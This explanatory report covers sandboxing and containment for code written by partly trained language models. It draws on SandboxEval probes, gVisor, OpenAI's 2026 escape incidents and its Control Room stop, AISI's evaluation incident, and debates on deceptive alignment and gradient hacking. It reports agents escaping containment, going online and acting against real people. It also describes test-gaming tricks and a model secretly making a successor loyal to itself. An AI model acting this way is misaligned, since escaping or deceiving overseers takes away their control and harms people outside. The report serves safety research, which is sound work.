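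A virtual machine contains an operating system with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor shares out the real machine's processor and memory, and supplies imitation disks and network cards. To reach the engineer's file, the program would usually have to break out through the hypervisor or one of those imitation devices. However, Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills.

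| Barrier | What it adds | What the code still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Its own memory, and a way to kill it | The user's files and permissions, the network, the kernel |
| Container | Its own files, process list and network settings | The kernel |
| gVisor | A second kernel that handles most requests | The kernel, through fewer kinds of request |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system | The hypervisor and the hardware |

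None of these barriers blocks network access by itself. Containers and virtual machines usually have a connection unless someone removes or restricts it, because most software needs one. A strong barrier also doesn't guarantee that each program starts in a clean environment. If a developer runs 2,624 programs in the same virtual machine, a file left by the first may still be there when the last one runs. Creating a new environment for each program prevents this but takes longer.

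### The HumanEval paper and the public software

Chen and colleagues ran the model's programs in a gVisor container for the original HumanEval experiments, as Rabin and colleagues note. Users of the public software have to provide their own sandbox.

Protection is much weaker when an engineer enables code execution and runs the software directly on a laptop. The generated code then runs in a separate Python process with a time limit and some functions disabled. The process keeps the permissions of the engineer's account, and any function that isn't disabled can use them. It also keeps the network connection, and any files it writes outside its temporary folder remain after the test.

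The two setups would usually produce the same score, because nearly all the programs only compare numbers or rearrange text. A published HumanEval score therefore doesn't indicate how safely the developer ran the programs.

Rabin and colleagues have seen individual researchers run generated code on personal laptops with few or no protections, perhaps because of deadlines. They present this as an anecdote, without estimating how common it is. Their account is plausible because some test packages run code on the user's own machine by default.

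### Fifty-one checks on one sandbox

Rabin and colleagues at the nonprofit UL Research Institutes created SandboxEval to test the sandbox instead of the model. Each of its 51 small Python programs tries something that malicious code might try. The result is "accessed" if the attempt works, "denied" if it doesn't, and "unknown" if the researchers can't tell. The programs run when an evaluation scores the model's answers, which is also when HumanEval executes code.

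The researchers wrote the programs by hand. They had first tried to generate them with three small Code Llama models, asking each for ten versions of every program. On average, about 16% of the output was valid Python, or 40% after they removed the explanations the models had mixed into the code. Most of the valid programs still didn't run properly, often because they lacked a necessary import or used made-up inputs.

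The researchers then ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform for testing AI systems. Dyff runs each untrusted program as an ordinary user in its own container, under gVisor, with limits on time and computing resources. A network rule blocks all traffic except to a few internal addresses that the cluster needs to function. If the program needs data, Dyff supplies a read-only copy.

| What the programs tried to do | Number of programs | Result on Dyff |
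|---|---|---|
| Learn about the system | 10 | Mostly accessed, but sensors, other users and their processes stayed hidden |
| Explore folders and file details | 9 | Accessed, within the container |
| Change files or their permissions | 17 | Possible in only two system folders |
| Contact the outside world | 8 | All denied |
| Cause serious damage, such as a shutdown | 7 | All denied |

Most of what the programs could read described the container and would be little help in reaching the host. The exception was a set of environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Some held keys and internet addresses, and the researchers reviewed whether the container needed them.

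gVisor couldn't have prevented this, because the keys were already inside the container. The closed network made them much less useful to a malicious program, but didn't make the problem disappear. If a test saves whatever a program prints, the program could print a key, and the key would stay in the log for anyone who later opened it.

The code could write only to a folder for temporary files and to `/proc`, where Linux presents information about running processes as files. A search ten folders deep found 5,901 writable files, but this is less serious than it sounds because they were all in those two locations. Attempts to rename, move or delete files in other folders failed, and the code could not access the system administrator's home folder.

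The researchers also tried the programs on a research laptop. Every attempt at outside communication that had failed on Dyff succeeded there, including file transfers and remote connections, and so did the attempt to shut down the computer. This is good evidence that the difference between the HumanEval paper's sandbox and an unprotected laptop matters in practice.

A result of "denied" is weaker evidence for some programs than for others, because the researchers didn't carry out every harmful action. To see whether code could change a file, they generally checked its permissions without changing anything. For some of the riskier programs they used a harmless substitute, such as writing a few random bytes instead of filling the disk. This was sensible, since a badly configured sandbox might have allowed the real action, but it means some results are inferences.

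The suite also tests only whether a sandbox permits an action, not whether a skilled attacker could break gVisor or the kernel. A perfect result would show that the engineers had configured the sandbox correctly, which matters because a configuration mistake can let even clumsy code do damage. None of the 51 programs checks what remains after a job ends. Files in Dyff's temporary folder are harmless if the platform deletes the container after each job, but could affect later tests if the platform reused it.

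### What stronger isolation costs

A sandbox that imitates a kernel can slow programs down or break them, which might lead a developer to drop it. The best evidence on this is *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026), written by engineers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company that runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for the reinforcement learning of agents. The article appears on the gVisor project's own website, which is likely to favor success stories, and it doesn't concern pretraining. But Tencent's agent training and code tests of a checkpoint both involve running model-written code and checking the result.

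Tencent chose gVisor over lightweight virtual machines partly because of cost. Tan and colleagues write that lightweight virtual machines need direct access to a physical machine, while gVisor can run inside an ordinary virtual machine, starts faster and uses fewer resources.

The engineers ran 74,379 software tasks both in ordinary containers and under gVisor to measure what they lost by using gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% in ordinary containers. Under gVisor, it was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after the engineers fixed the faults they found. Some software tests pass or fail partly by chance, and one that the engineers examined had about a 33% chance of failing in any environment, so gVisor's small final lead doesn't mean that it runs programs better than Linux does.

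The initial gap of 1.6 points matters more to anyone who uses a sandbox to measure a model, because each of the roughly 1,200 tasks it represents could be a working program that the grader marks wrong. The effect varied between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2, all 89 tasks passed in an ordinary container, but only 84 passed under gVisor at first and 87 after the fixes. On SWE-bench Verified, 2 of the 500 tasks initially failed under gVisor, and later none did.

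A developer whose scores fall after a move to gVisor might therefore blame the model or give up on the sandbox. Tan and colleagues recommend first running the same command in an ordinary container to find out whether gVisor caused the failure. When testing a checkpoint, the developer could run known correct solutions in both, so that the model's own code never has to run outside the stronger sandbox.

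Tests during pretraining need few sandboxes compared with the more than one million that Tencent uses in a day. At 20 programs per problem, HumanEval requires running 3,280 programs per checkpoint, so one million sandboxes would give every program its own at about 300 checkpoints. Computing cost is therefore a weak reason for a large developer to run a checkpoint's code without proper isolation. A small team may have a better reason, because someone has to set up the sandbox and investigate the failures.

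Tencent's figures measure whether programs work correctly inside gVisor. They don't measure how well gVisor resists an attack.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI models got past the company's containment during evaluations in July 2026 (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) and during reinforcement learning in September (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026).

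These were highly capable models working as agents, not base checkpoints taking text-only tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that in July they also had reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full extent of their hacking ability. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about what a half-trained model's HumanEval answers might do. But they show that a leading developer can overestimate its own containment, which matters for any untrusted code that runs on the same systems.

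In August, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for model-generated code and for software that handles model outputs. It also rearranged its networks, with new barriers designed so that breaking into one job or supporting service wouldn't be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. It also began investing in using its own models to continuously simulate attacks on these barriers and find weaknesses.

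In October, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to public release. The fullest news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three layers of isolation for research. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a boundary around the cluster blocks internet access.

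After the September incident, OpenAI also added blocks in two independent layers. If each of two barriers failed once in 100 attempts, for unrelated reasons, both would fail together only once in 10,000. But if both relied on the same service, a fault in that service could open both.

OpenAI also needed a faster way to stop a model. In September, its monitoring system detected the agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the job. Control Room, the central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, addresses this delay. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

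1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to stop.
2. When that job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request and the model writes nothing more.

The wait can last up to 35 seconds because the software briefly reuses the results of recent permission checks. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses requests until the service returns. The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. By November, it covered all of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models, and the company was extending it to others.

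### Which changes would cover a code test during pretraining

Of these measures, the requirement for stronger sandboxes is the most relevant to a HumanEval test on a base checkpoint, because it covers jobs that execute model-generated code, and HumanEval does this however weak the model is. But OpenAI lists it among its requirements for frontier research, which it was still putting into practice in August. A checkpoint of its next flagship model would presumably count as frontier research, but a small experimental model might not.

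The strictest security level applies to Astra, to models specialised in cybersecurity, and to other cyber-related work. OpenAI likewise tied isolated testing environments and restricted network access to "higher-capability models and associated activities". An ordinary programming test on an early checkpoint might fit neither description, even if the finished model would later qualify. Whether these protections apply depends on how the company rates the unfinished model, as it does for OpenAI's monitoring.

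The rule about software that handles model outputs could apply even to tests that never run any code. In an in-loop evaluation, the training program, which has access to the weights, may also extract and grade the answers. To isolate the grading, a developer would have to move it to another process or, preferably, another machine. That is a bigger change than sandboxing a Python interpreter, although a short text answer also poses much less risk.

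The internet block should cover an in-loop test automatically, because the test runs inside the training cluster. Coverage is less certain for a separate job that loads a saved checkpoint. 日本時事新聞 describes an isolated research environment for both testing and training, so such a job should have the same protection if it runs there. The block would not apply if an engineer copied the generated programs to a laptop and ran them. It also does little to separate machines within the cluster from each other, which internal network barriers are meant to do.

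Control Room would help least, because it stops a model from writing but does not stop running programs. In HumanEval, the model has finished its answer before the Python process starts, so blocking further output would not affect that process. The test software's own time limit would normally end the process within seconds. The example that comes with OpenAI's public software runs 34 programs a second, and at that speed about 1,200 programs could run during the 35-second wait alone.

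The same stop works much better against an agent, which needs new output from the model for every command. Even then, a process the agent had started in the background might keep running. OpenAI may well have other ways to kill such processes, but it has presented Control Room as a way to halt model output.

### What other organisations disclose

Most recent disclosures about containment followed incidents with agents. AISI, an evaluator rather than a developer, describes its response to one in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During one of its cyber evaluations, agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments.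 By October 1 it was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

AISI had given those agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. A stronger container or virtual machine would not have helped much, because the connection was part of the test. A much simpler evaluation can have the same problem if an engineer leaves the network on so that generated code can download a software package.

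If a developer sends a checkpoint to outside testers who run it in their own sandbox, the developer's precautions no longer determine what the model's code can reach. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system over the internet. Meta attributed this to a configuration mistake by an independent testing company. Anthropic also disclosed security incidents.

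Much less public information is available about routine code tests. The HumanEval paper and Tencent name their sandboxes. Cerebras makes execution a separate step, which protects the training run, but each customer chooses where the code runs. These accounts don't establish what the largest developers use when they run code from a partly trained model.

A developer could fill most of this gap with one paragraph in a model report, naming the barrier, stating what the code can read and contact, and explaining whether each program gets a new environment. The developer could also run SandboxEval on the environment and fix any problems it reveals before publishing the paragraph.

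## Whether an unfinished model could do harm through its test outputs

How much a sandbox has to hold back depends on what the model puts into it. Three conditions determine whether a model could do harm through the text or code it writes in a test:

- Ability: the model can write harmful text or code that works.
- Tendency: it is likely to do so when nobody has asked.
- Situational awareness: it knows enough about its circumstances to aim its output at a particular reader or system.

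An accident needs only a little ability. Suppose a programming test asks for a function that deletes one experiment's files, and the model writes:

```
def clear_run(base, name):
    shutil.rmtree(os.path.join(base, name))
```

The function works for ordinary names, but if `name` is empty, it deletes the whole `base` folder, including every other experiment in it. A model can make this mistake without having a goal or any awareness that it is being tested, and a good human programmer could make it too.

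Accidents could be most common partway through training. The chance that a program does accidental damage is the chance that it runs at all, multiplied by the chance that a running program contains a dangerous mistake. In an invented example, 5% of an early checkpoint's programs run and 1 in 1,000 of those is dangerous, or 1 in 20,000 overall. A later checkpoint gets 60% of its programs to run and 1 in 2,000 of those is dangerous, which raises the overall rate to about 1 in 3,300. For a skilled model with figures of 95% and 1 in 20,000, the rate falls to about 1 in 21,000. The example shows why a weak model's code isn't necessarily safe to run.

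Deliberate harm requires more, and how much more depends on the harm.

| Harm | Ability | Tendency | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty program deletes files | A little | Not needed | Not needed |
| A program attacks whatever machine runs it | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The model plays a manipulative character and influences whoever reads the text | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
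| The model writes a message for the engineer who checks failed answers | Needed | Needed | Needed |

### How soon a model can write something usable

The best public record of how writing ability grows during pretraining comes from How2Bench, the benchmark of how-to instructions in *How2Everything*. Each of its 7,000 tasks, taken from web pages, gives the model a goal, a list of materials and a number of steps to write. A second model compares the answer with the original instructions and looks for a critical failure, meaning a mistake that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. One answer, about selling a share of a jointly owned apartment, failed because it left out a 30-day wait in which the co-owners could decide to buy.

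The score is the percentage of answers without a critical failure. OLMo 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 0.09 at step 9,000, or about 6 usable answers out of 7,000. It scored 10.43 at the end of its main pretraining stage, or about 730 usable answers, and 22.29 after mid-training.

| Point in training | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of main pretraining | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.79 |
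| 5% | 0.56 | 2.61 | 8.60 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 7.10 | 10.86 |
| End of main pretraining | 1.59 | 10.43 | 17.74 |
| After mid-training | 6.39 | 22.29 | 35.50 |
| After post-training | 5.96 | 27.36 | 40.56 |

Models early in pretraining differ widely in ability. The larger Olmo 3 model scored 6.21 after 1% of its main stage, slightly more than OLMo 2 1B scored after all its training.

OLMo 2 7B's answers took the right form before their content was correct. At training step 9,000, 38% of the answers had the wrong number of steps, and 19% repeated a step word for word. By training step 46,000, those figures had fallen to 7% and 6%. The score then quadrupled by the end of the main stage, though the number of steps did not improve further. An engineer who glances at a few neat numbered lists could easily overestimate what the model can do.

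How2Bench covers cooking, repairs, travel and similar subjects, not hacking or manipulation, so a score of 10 doesn't mean that a model would succeed at one in ten harmful tasks. Its results do suggest that long plans are hard for small models. For the post-trained version of Olmo 3 7B, each extra step multiplied the odds of a usable answer by about 0.756, so going from 5 steps to 15 would cut the odds to about 6% of what they were. An attack that needs 15 correct steps is much less likely to work than a single careless line of code that deletes a folder.

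Likelihood scoring wouldn't necessarily have shown when this ability appeared. The researchers also ranked nine checkpoints of each model by the probability each checkpoint gave to the original instructions. For OLMo 2 1B, this ranking almost matched the ranking by usable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.967, but for OLMo 2 32B the correlation was only 0.233. A developer who avoids generation to keep tests safe may therefore have less reliable information about models that can write more usable answers.

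### Checkpoints can do more than their scores suggest

A checkpoint from the middle of a run is usually worse than a model given a complete training run on the same amount of text. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by comparing separate models trained on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run.

On tests in which the model only predicts the next words, the model fully trained on 40 billion tokens and the matching checkpoint scored almost the same, at 49.38% and 49.06%. The researchers then gave both models the same short round of training on 100,000 examples and tested them on easy competition mathematics. With 16 attempts at each of the easiest problems, the fully trained model solved 17.96% and the checkpoint 9.38%. The fully trained model also did better at 20 billion tokens, but by a smaller margin.

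Qi and colleagues attribute much of this to the learning rate, which a complete run lowers towards the end. Marin's team lowered it from time to time for the same reason.

This lag makes the test a little safer, because the checkpoint that writes the answers is the weaker version, but it also makes the score a worse guide to what someone could do with the weights. A thief or a hurried developer could get a better model by lowering the learning rate for a short stretch, without repeating the run.

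Post-training can bring out much more ability than a model shows in ordinary tests. *How2Everything* applied the same post-training recipe to several pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Reinforcement learning added 3.56 points to the How2Bench score when it started from a checkpoint 10% of the way through pretraining, and 20.33 points when it started from the end. The base model's score rose much less between those two points, from 16.00 to 21.59. At least on this benchmark, an ordinary test of the model's answers therefore missed most of what it gained from the last 90% of pretraining.

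### Small open models and frontier models

Nearly all this evidence comes from small models. Qi and colleagues studied models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the largest model with public checkpoints in the How2Bench results has 32 billion. Frontier developers don't publish the same curves for their own runs, and their models have recently been improving faster.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published some of the company's pretraining results and proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. The logarithm of perplexity is the average next-token loss, which training reduces, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The results cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's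 codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The test text came from a codebase, and predicting code well is close to the skill a programming test measures, although a lower loss can't be converted directly into a number of working exploits. A checkpoint halfway through a 2026 frontier run could be much better at programming than any finished OLMo 2 model.

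Better pretraining also seems to help models reason without writing anything down. In a November 2026 study of what makes models hard to monitor, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity were better at this, and that some architectural changes also improved it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence for the link and cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers more than once.

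This weakens but doesn't overturn the argument that a short answer is safe because the model can't do much thinking in a single forward pass. The correlation that draganover describes is between a base model's perplexity and what its fine-tuned version can do, so it doesn't show that a half-trained base model uses the same ability in a multiple-choice test. And if a test records only the probabilities of two fixed answers, a model that is better at silent reasoning can still affect only those probabilities.

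### Long-term goals in pretraining

A model can be capable without being inclined to cause harm. Many people worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal of its own, realises that it is in training, and behaves well until it can pursue the goal without interference. An online essay from the GPT-4 era estimates that this is less than 1% likely for transformative AI built with current methods. It argues that pretraining is very unlikely to produce two of the necessary conditions, long-term goals and situational awareness.

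The argument against a model having long-term goals starts from teacher forcing, which means that the next word in training always comes from the document, whatever the model predicts. The model therefore can't gain anything later by making a worse prediction now. If it had a longer-term goal, acting on that goal would sometimes make its predictions less accurate, and training would weaken the goal.

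The essay then considers whether deception could benefit a model. A model that already knew it was in training might predict well in order to survive until it could escape. But a frontier run lasts for weeks, and oversight continues after it, so this would help only a model that cared about the distant future. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, takes small steps in whichever direction reduces the current loss. A goal that extended slightly further into the future would bring some of the drawbacks of deception and none of its benefits, so small steps would not lead to the long-term goals that deception requires.

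The essay argues that situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge that it is a language model in training, wouldn't improve its predictions, because most web text contains no clue that its reader is such a model. It also argues that situational awareness and long-term goals each help a model deceive only if it already has the other, so training wouldn't favor developing either one first.

One reader replied that if a model was deceptive after fine-tuning, it had most likely become so in pretraining. The reader argued that "predict tokens well" and "predict fine-tuning tokens well" are similar aims, so a model with the first could easily move to the second. Developing deception during fine-tuning, the reader thought, would take a similarly big leap. Another reader thought a model was very unlikely to have any stable goal after pretraining alone, and offered to bet on it.

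A third reply was that a model might need to act and see the results before it could understand its own place in the world. The strong form of this claim can't be right, because pretraining clearly teaches models a lot about cause and effect that helps them later. But a pretrained model might still have gaps in what it knows about its own role, which fine-tuning could fill.

The argument about long-term goals is fairly sound. Teacher forcing does cut the link between what a model predicts and what it reads next. The main weakness is the assumption that a deceptive model has to develop through a series of small steps that each bring a benefit. The first reader thought deception might be the simpler solution for a network to find. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, another forum post, argues instead that pretending to be something takes more work than being it, so training should favor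 the honest version. Neither offers a measurement that would settle the question.

The argument about situational awareness is weaker than it once was, because a model can learn about AI training without any goal that makes the knowledge useful. The argument depends on the assumption that a model would learn this only if it helped the model deceive. But a large amount of text now discusses AI, and a model needs to know how AI systems work to predict that text. In one recent experiment, a filter for discussion of AI and for hostile intelligent machines flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The filter was deliberately broad, so the share that explains how training works must be much smaller.

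### Imitating a misaligned AI

A base model can also write something harmful without having a lasting goal, because it continues documents, and some documents contain liars, manipulators and rogue machines. It learned deceitful behavior from human writing. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* points out that if a prompt would usually lead to deceitful behavior in a book or on the internet, a base model will often produce it.

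Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI affects how a base model portrays one. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The models differed in what they read about AI:

- The baseline model read ordinary data.
- The filtered model read data from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI.
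- A third model read the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly.
- A fourth read the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text. They included research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction, all written by other language models.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it questions with two possible actions. In one question, the AI has to design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the goals its developers specified, or make it appear to follow those goals while secretly being loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers asked each of the 4,174 questions in eight formats, with the answers in both orders.

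| Model | Misaligned choices on topics covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The baseline's 45% and the 51% for the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI are both close to that, so neither shows a strong preference for misbehavior. Those extra documents also made no difference on other topics. The fall to 9%, and to 6% on topics the synthetic documents didn't cover, is much stronger evidence that a base model can have a stable picture of how an AI behaves, and that about 1% of its training data can change that picture a great deal.

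The researchers also tried adding the synthetic documents only in mid-training, or only in the last 1% of base training. The later they added them, the more the base model's answers changed, even though the late versions used about a tenth as much synthetic text. A developer who tests an AI character's behavior halfway through pretraining could therefore get a different result a few days later, after a small change in the data.

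The effect persisted after post-training. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the post-trained baseline still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the baseline after post-training, so training on such documents doesn't always make the final assistant worse.

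Choosing an answer is very different from carrying out a plan. Tice and colleagues say their models couldn't handle realistic tests with tools and long tasks, and that their results measure a model's inclinations rather than its abilities. They also trained each model only once, because pretraining is expensive.

For ordinary tests, the prompt provides a good deal of protection. A HumanEval problem looks like the start of a Python file, so the most likely continuation is ordinary Python. The risk is greater when a prompt sets up a story in which an AI has power, has secrets or is threatened with shutdown, because many such stories go badly. Tests of a model's alignment often use such prompts. If the model only picks an answer, the test just produces a score, but if an agent program runs the commands that the character writes, they can have real effects even if the model is only continuing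 a story.

### What a model could know about its test

To aim a message at a particular engineer, a model would need to know that the engineer exists and will read it. A short programming problem provides neither fact. The model also has no memory of previous problems, so it couldn't find out whether anybody had read a persuasive message it wrote in an earlier answer.

The model could still recognise the test. HumanEval and its grading software have been public for years, so the model's training data may include both, along with articles about how to cheat them. The model could use a known trick, such as returning an object that compares equal to everything, just because similar code in that data did. It would need some awareness of grading software to do this, but no awareness of the people who use it.

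An agent can learn about its surroundings as it works by listing files, reading settings and checking which other machines respond. In the SandboxEval experiments, programs inside a well-configured sandbox could still read environment variables, some of which held keys. An agent that found a username and a folder of evaluation logs would know much more about its situation than it had learned in pretraining. A developer can limit this by removing such details from the environment, which is easier than finding out what the model has inferred from its training data.

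Sustained deception also takes more than knowledge. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* argues that deceit becomes a serious danger only in a very capable system with long-term memory and a personality stable enough to stick to a plan. A base model answering separate questions has no such memory, and its character can change from one prompt to the next. In a long agent session, though, the model has memory until the session ends.

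### Gradient hacking

Unlike the possible harms discussed so far, gradient hacking would not depend on anything the model writes. In gradient hacking, a model deliberately influences how training changes its own weights, for example to protect a goal that training would otherwise remove.

In its simplest form, each update follows this rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the loss rises as the weight increases, and it depends on the probabilities that the model gives to the words of existing documents. The model's predictions during training therefore affect its own updates, and a capable enough model might in principle choose predictions that lead to the updates it prefers. Banning all text generation until the end of pretraining would not prevent this, because it doesn't require sampling any tokens. A test would not normally make it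 possible, because the weights stay fixed.

It is hard to see how the model would succeed. In the earlier example, a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". If it deliberately lowered that to 0.22, its loss would rise from about 1.2 bits to 2.2. The update would then strengthen the weights that favor "all" and weaken the ones that lowered its probability, including those responsible for the sabotage.

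*Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* makes this argument in general terms. It calls gradient hacking extremely hard in pretraining because the feedback from every token strengthens or weakens each part of the network according to how that part affects accuracy. The post allows an exception for flaws and approximations in the training software, such as gradient clipping, which shrinks any unusually large update. A burst of terrible predictions could trigger clipping and so reduce what the model learned from the rest of the batch, but the update would still discourage those predictions.

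Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable because the model's own choices determine which behavior the training program receives and rewards, whereas in pretraining the documents are the same whatever the model does.

This is a good theoretical argument, but the post reports no experiments. The argument supports the view that gradient hacking is very unlikely but doesn't rule it out, particularly for future models that understand their training software in detail. Even successful gradient hacking would change only the model's weights, so harm outside the training run would still require somebody to use the model or run its output.

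### Where pretraining ends

Mid-training makes the division between pretraining and post-training much less clear than many of these arguments assume. They treat pretraining as learning from internet text and post-training as learning to be an assistant, but developers now use mid-training to add instructions, worked reasoning and agent transcripts, which are records of an AI agent's commands and their results.

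Mid-training uses the same next-token step as earlier training, so the argument that this method gives a model no reason to develop long-term goals still applies, as does most of the argument against gradient hacking. Fine-tuning on example conversations also uses much the same method. The sharper change comes with reinforcement learning, when the model's own output starts to determine its training.

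Pretraining data changes, which undermines claims about what a base model was trained on. An agent transcript shows an AI with a task, tools and a computer. To predict the next command, the model has to follow the agent's plan over many steps. It can learn to imitate goal-directed behavior from this, even if it doesn't acquire a goal that persists across documents. These transcripts also describe a situation very like the one an agent test will put the model in, so the essay's point that most internet text gives a model no clue about its situation doesn't apply to them.

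A base model may also pick up habits from the models that wrote the transcripts it trains on, and those models have usually been through post-training. For example, it could copy a careless agent's commands. It is uncertain how much this affects a model's tendencies. The mid-training data in Tice and colleagues' experiments included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, partly to make the models familiar with the test format, but no separate collection of agent transcripts.

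The effect of mid-training on ability is easier to measure. OLMo 2 7B gained nearly 12 points on How2Bench in mid-training and only 5 in post-training, while Olmo 3 7B gained about 3 and 5, so the size of the gain depends on the data and the model. Qi and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion more tokens, mostly mathematics, before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model solved 21% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 6% without the extra training.

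Agent skills can develop in the same way. The 30-billion-parameter model that Qin and colleagues followed improved sharply at computer tasks during the first training stage that included agent records. Its developers still counted that stage as pretraining.

A safety rule that relaxes precautions for anything called a base model would relax them for such a checkpoint as well as for one that can barely write a sentence. Because the developer decides the order of the training data in advance, it could require a stronger sandbox from the first batch of agent transcripts, without waiting for a test score to rise.
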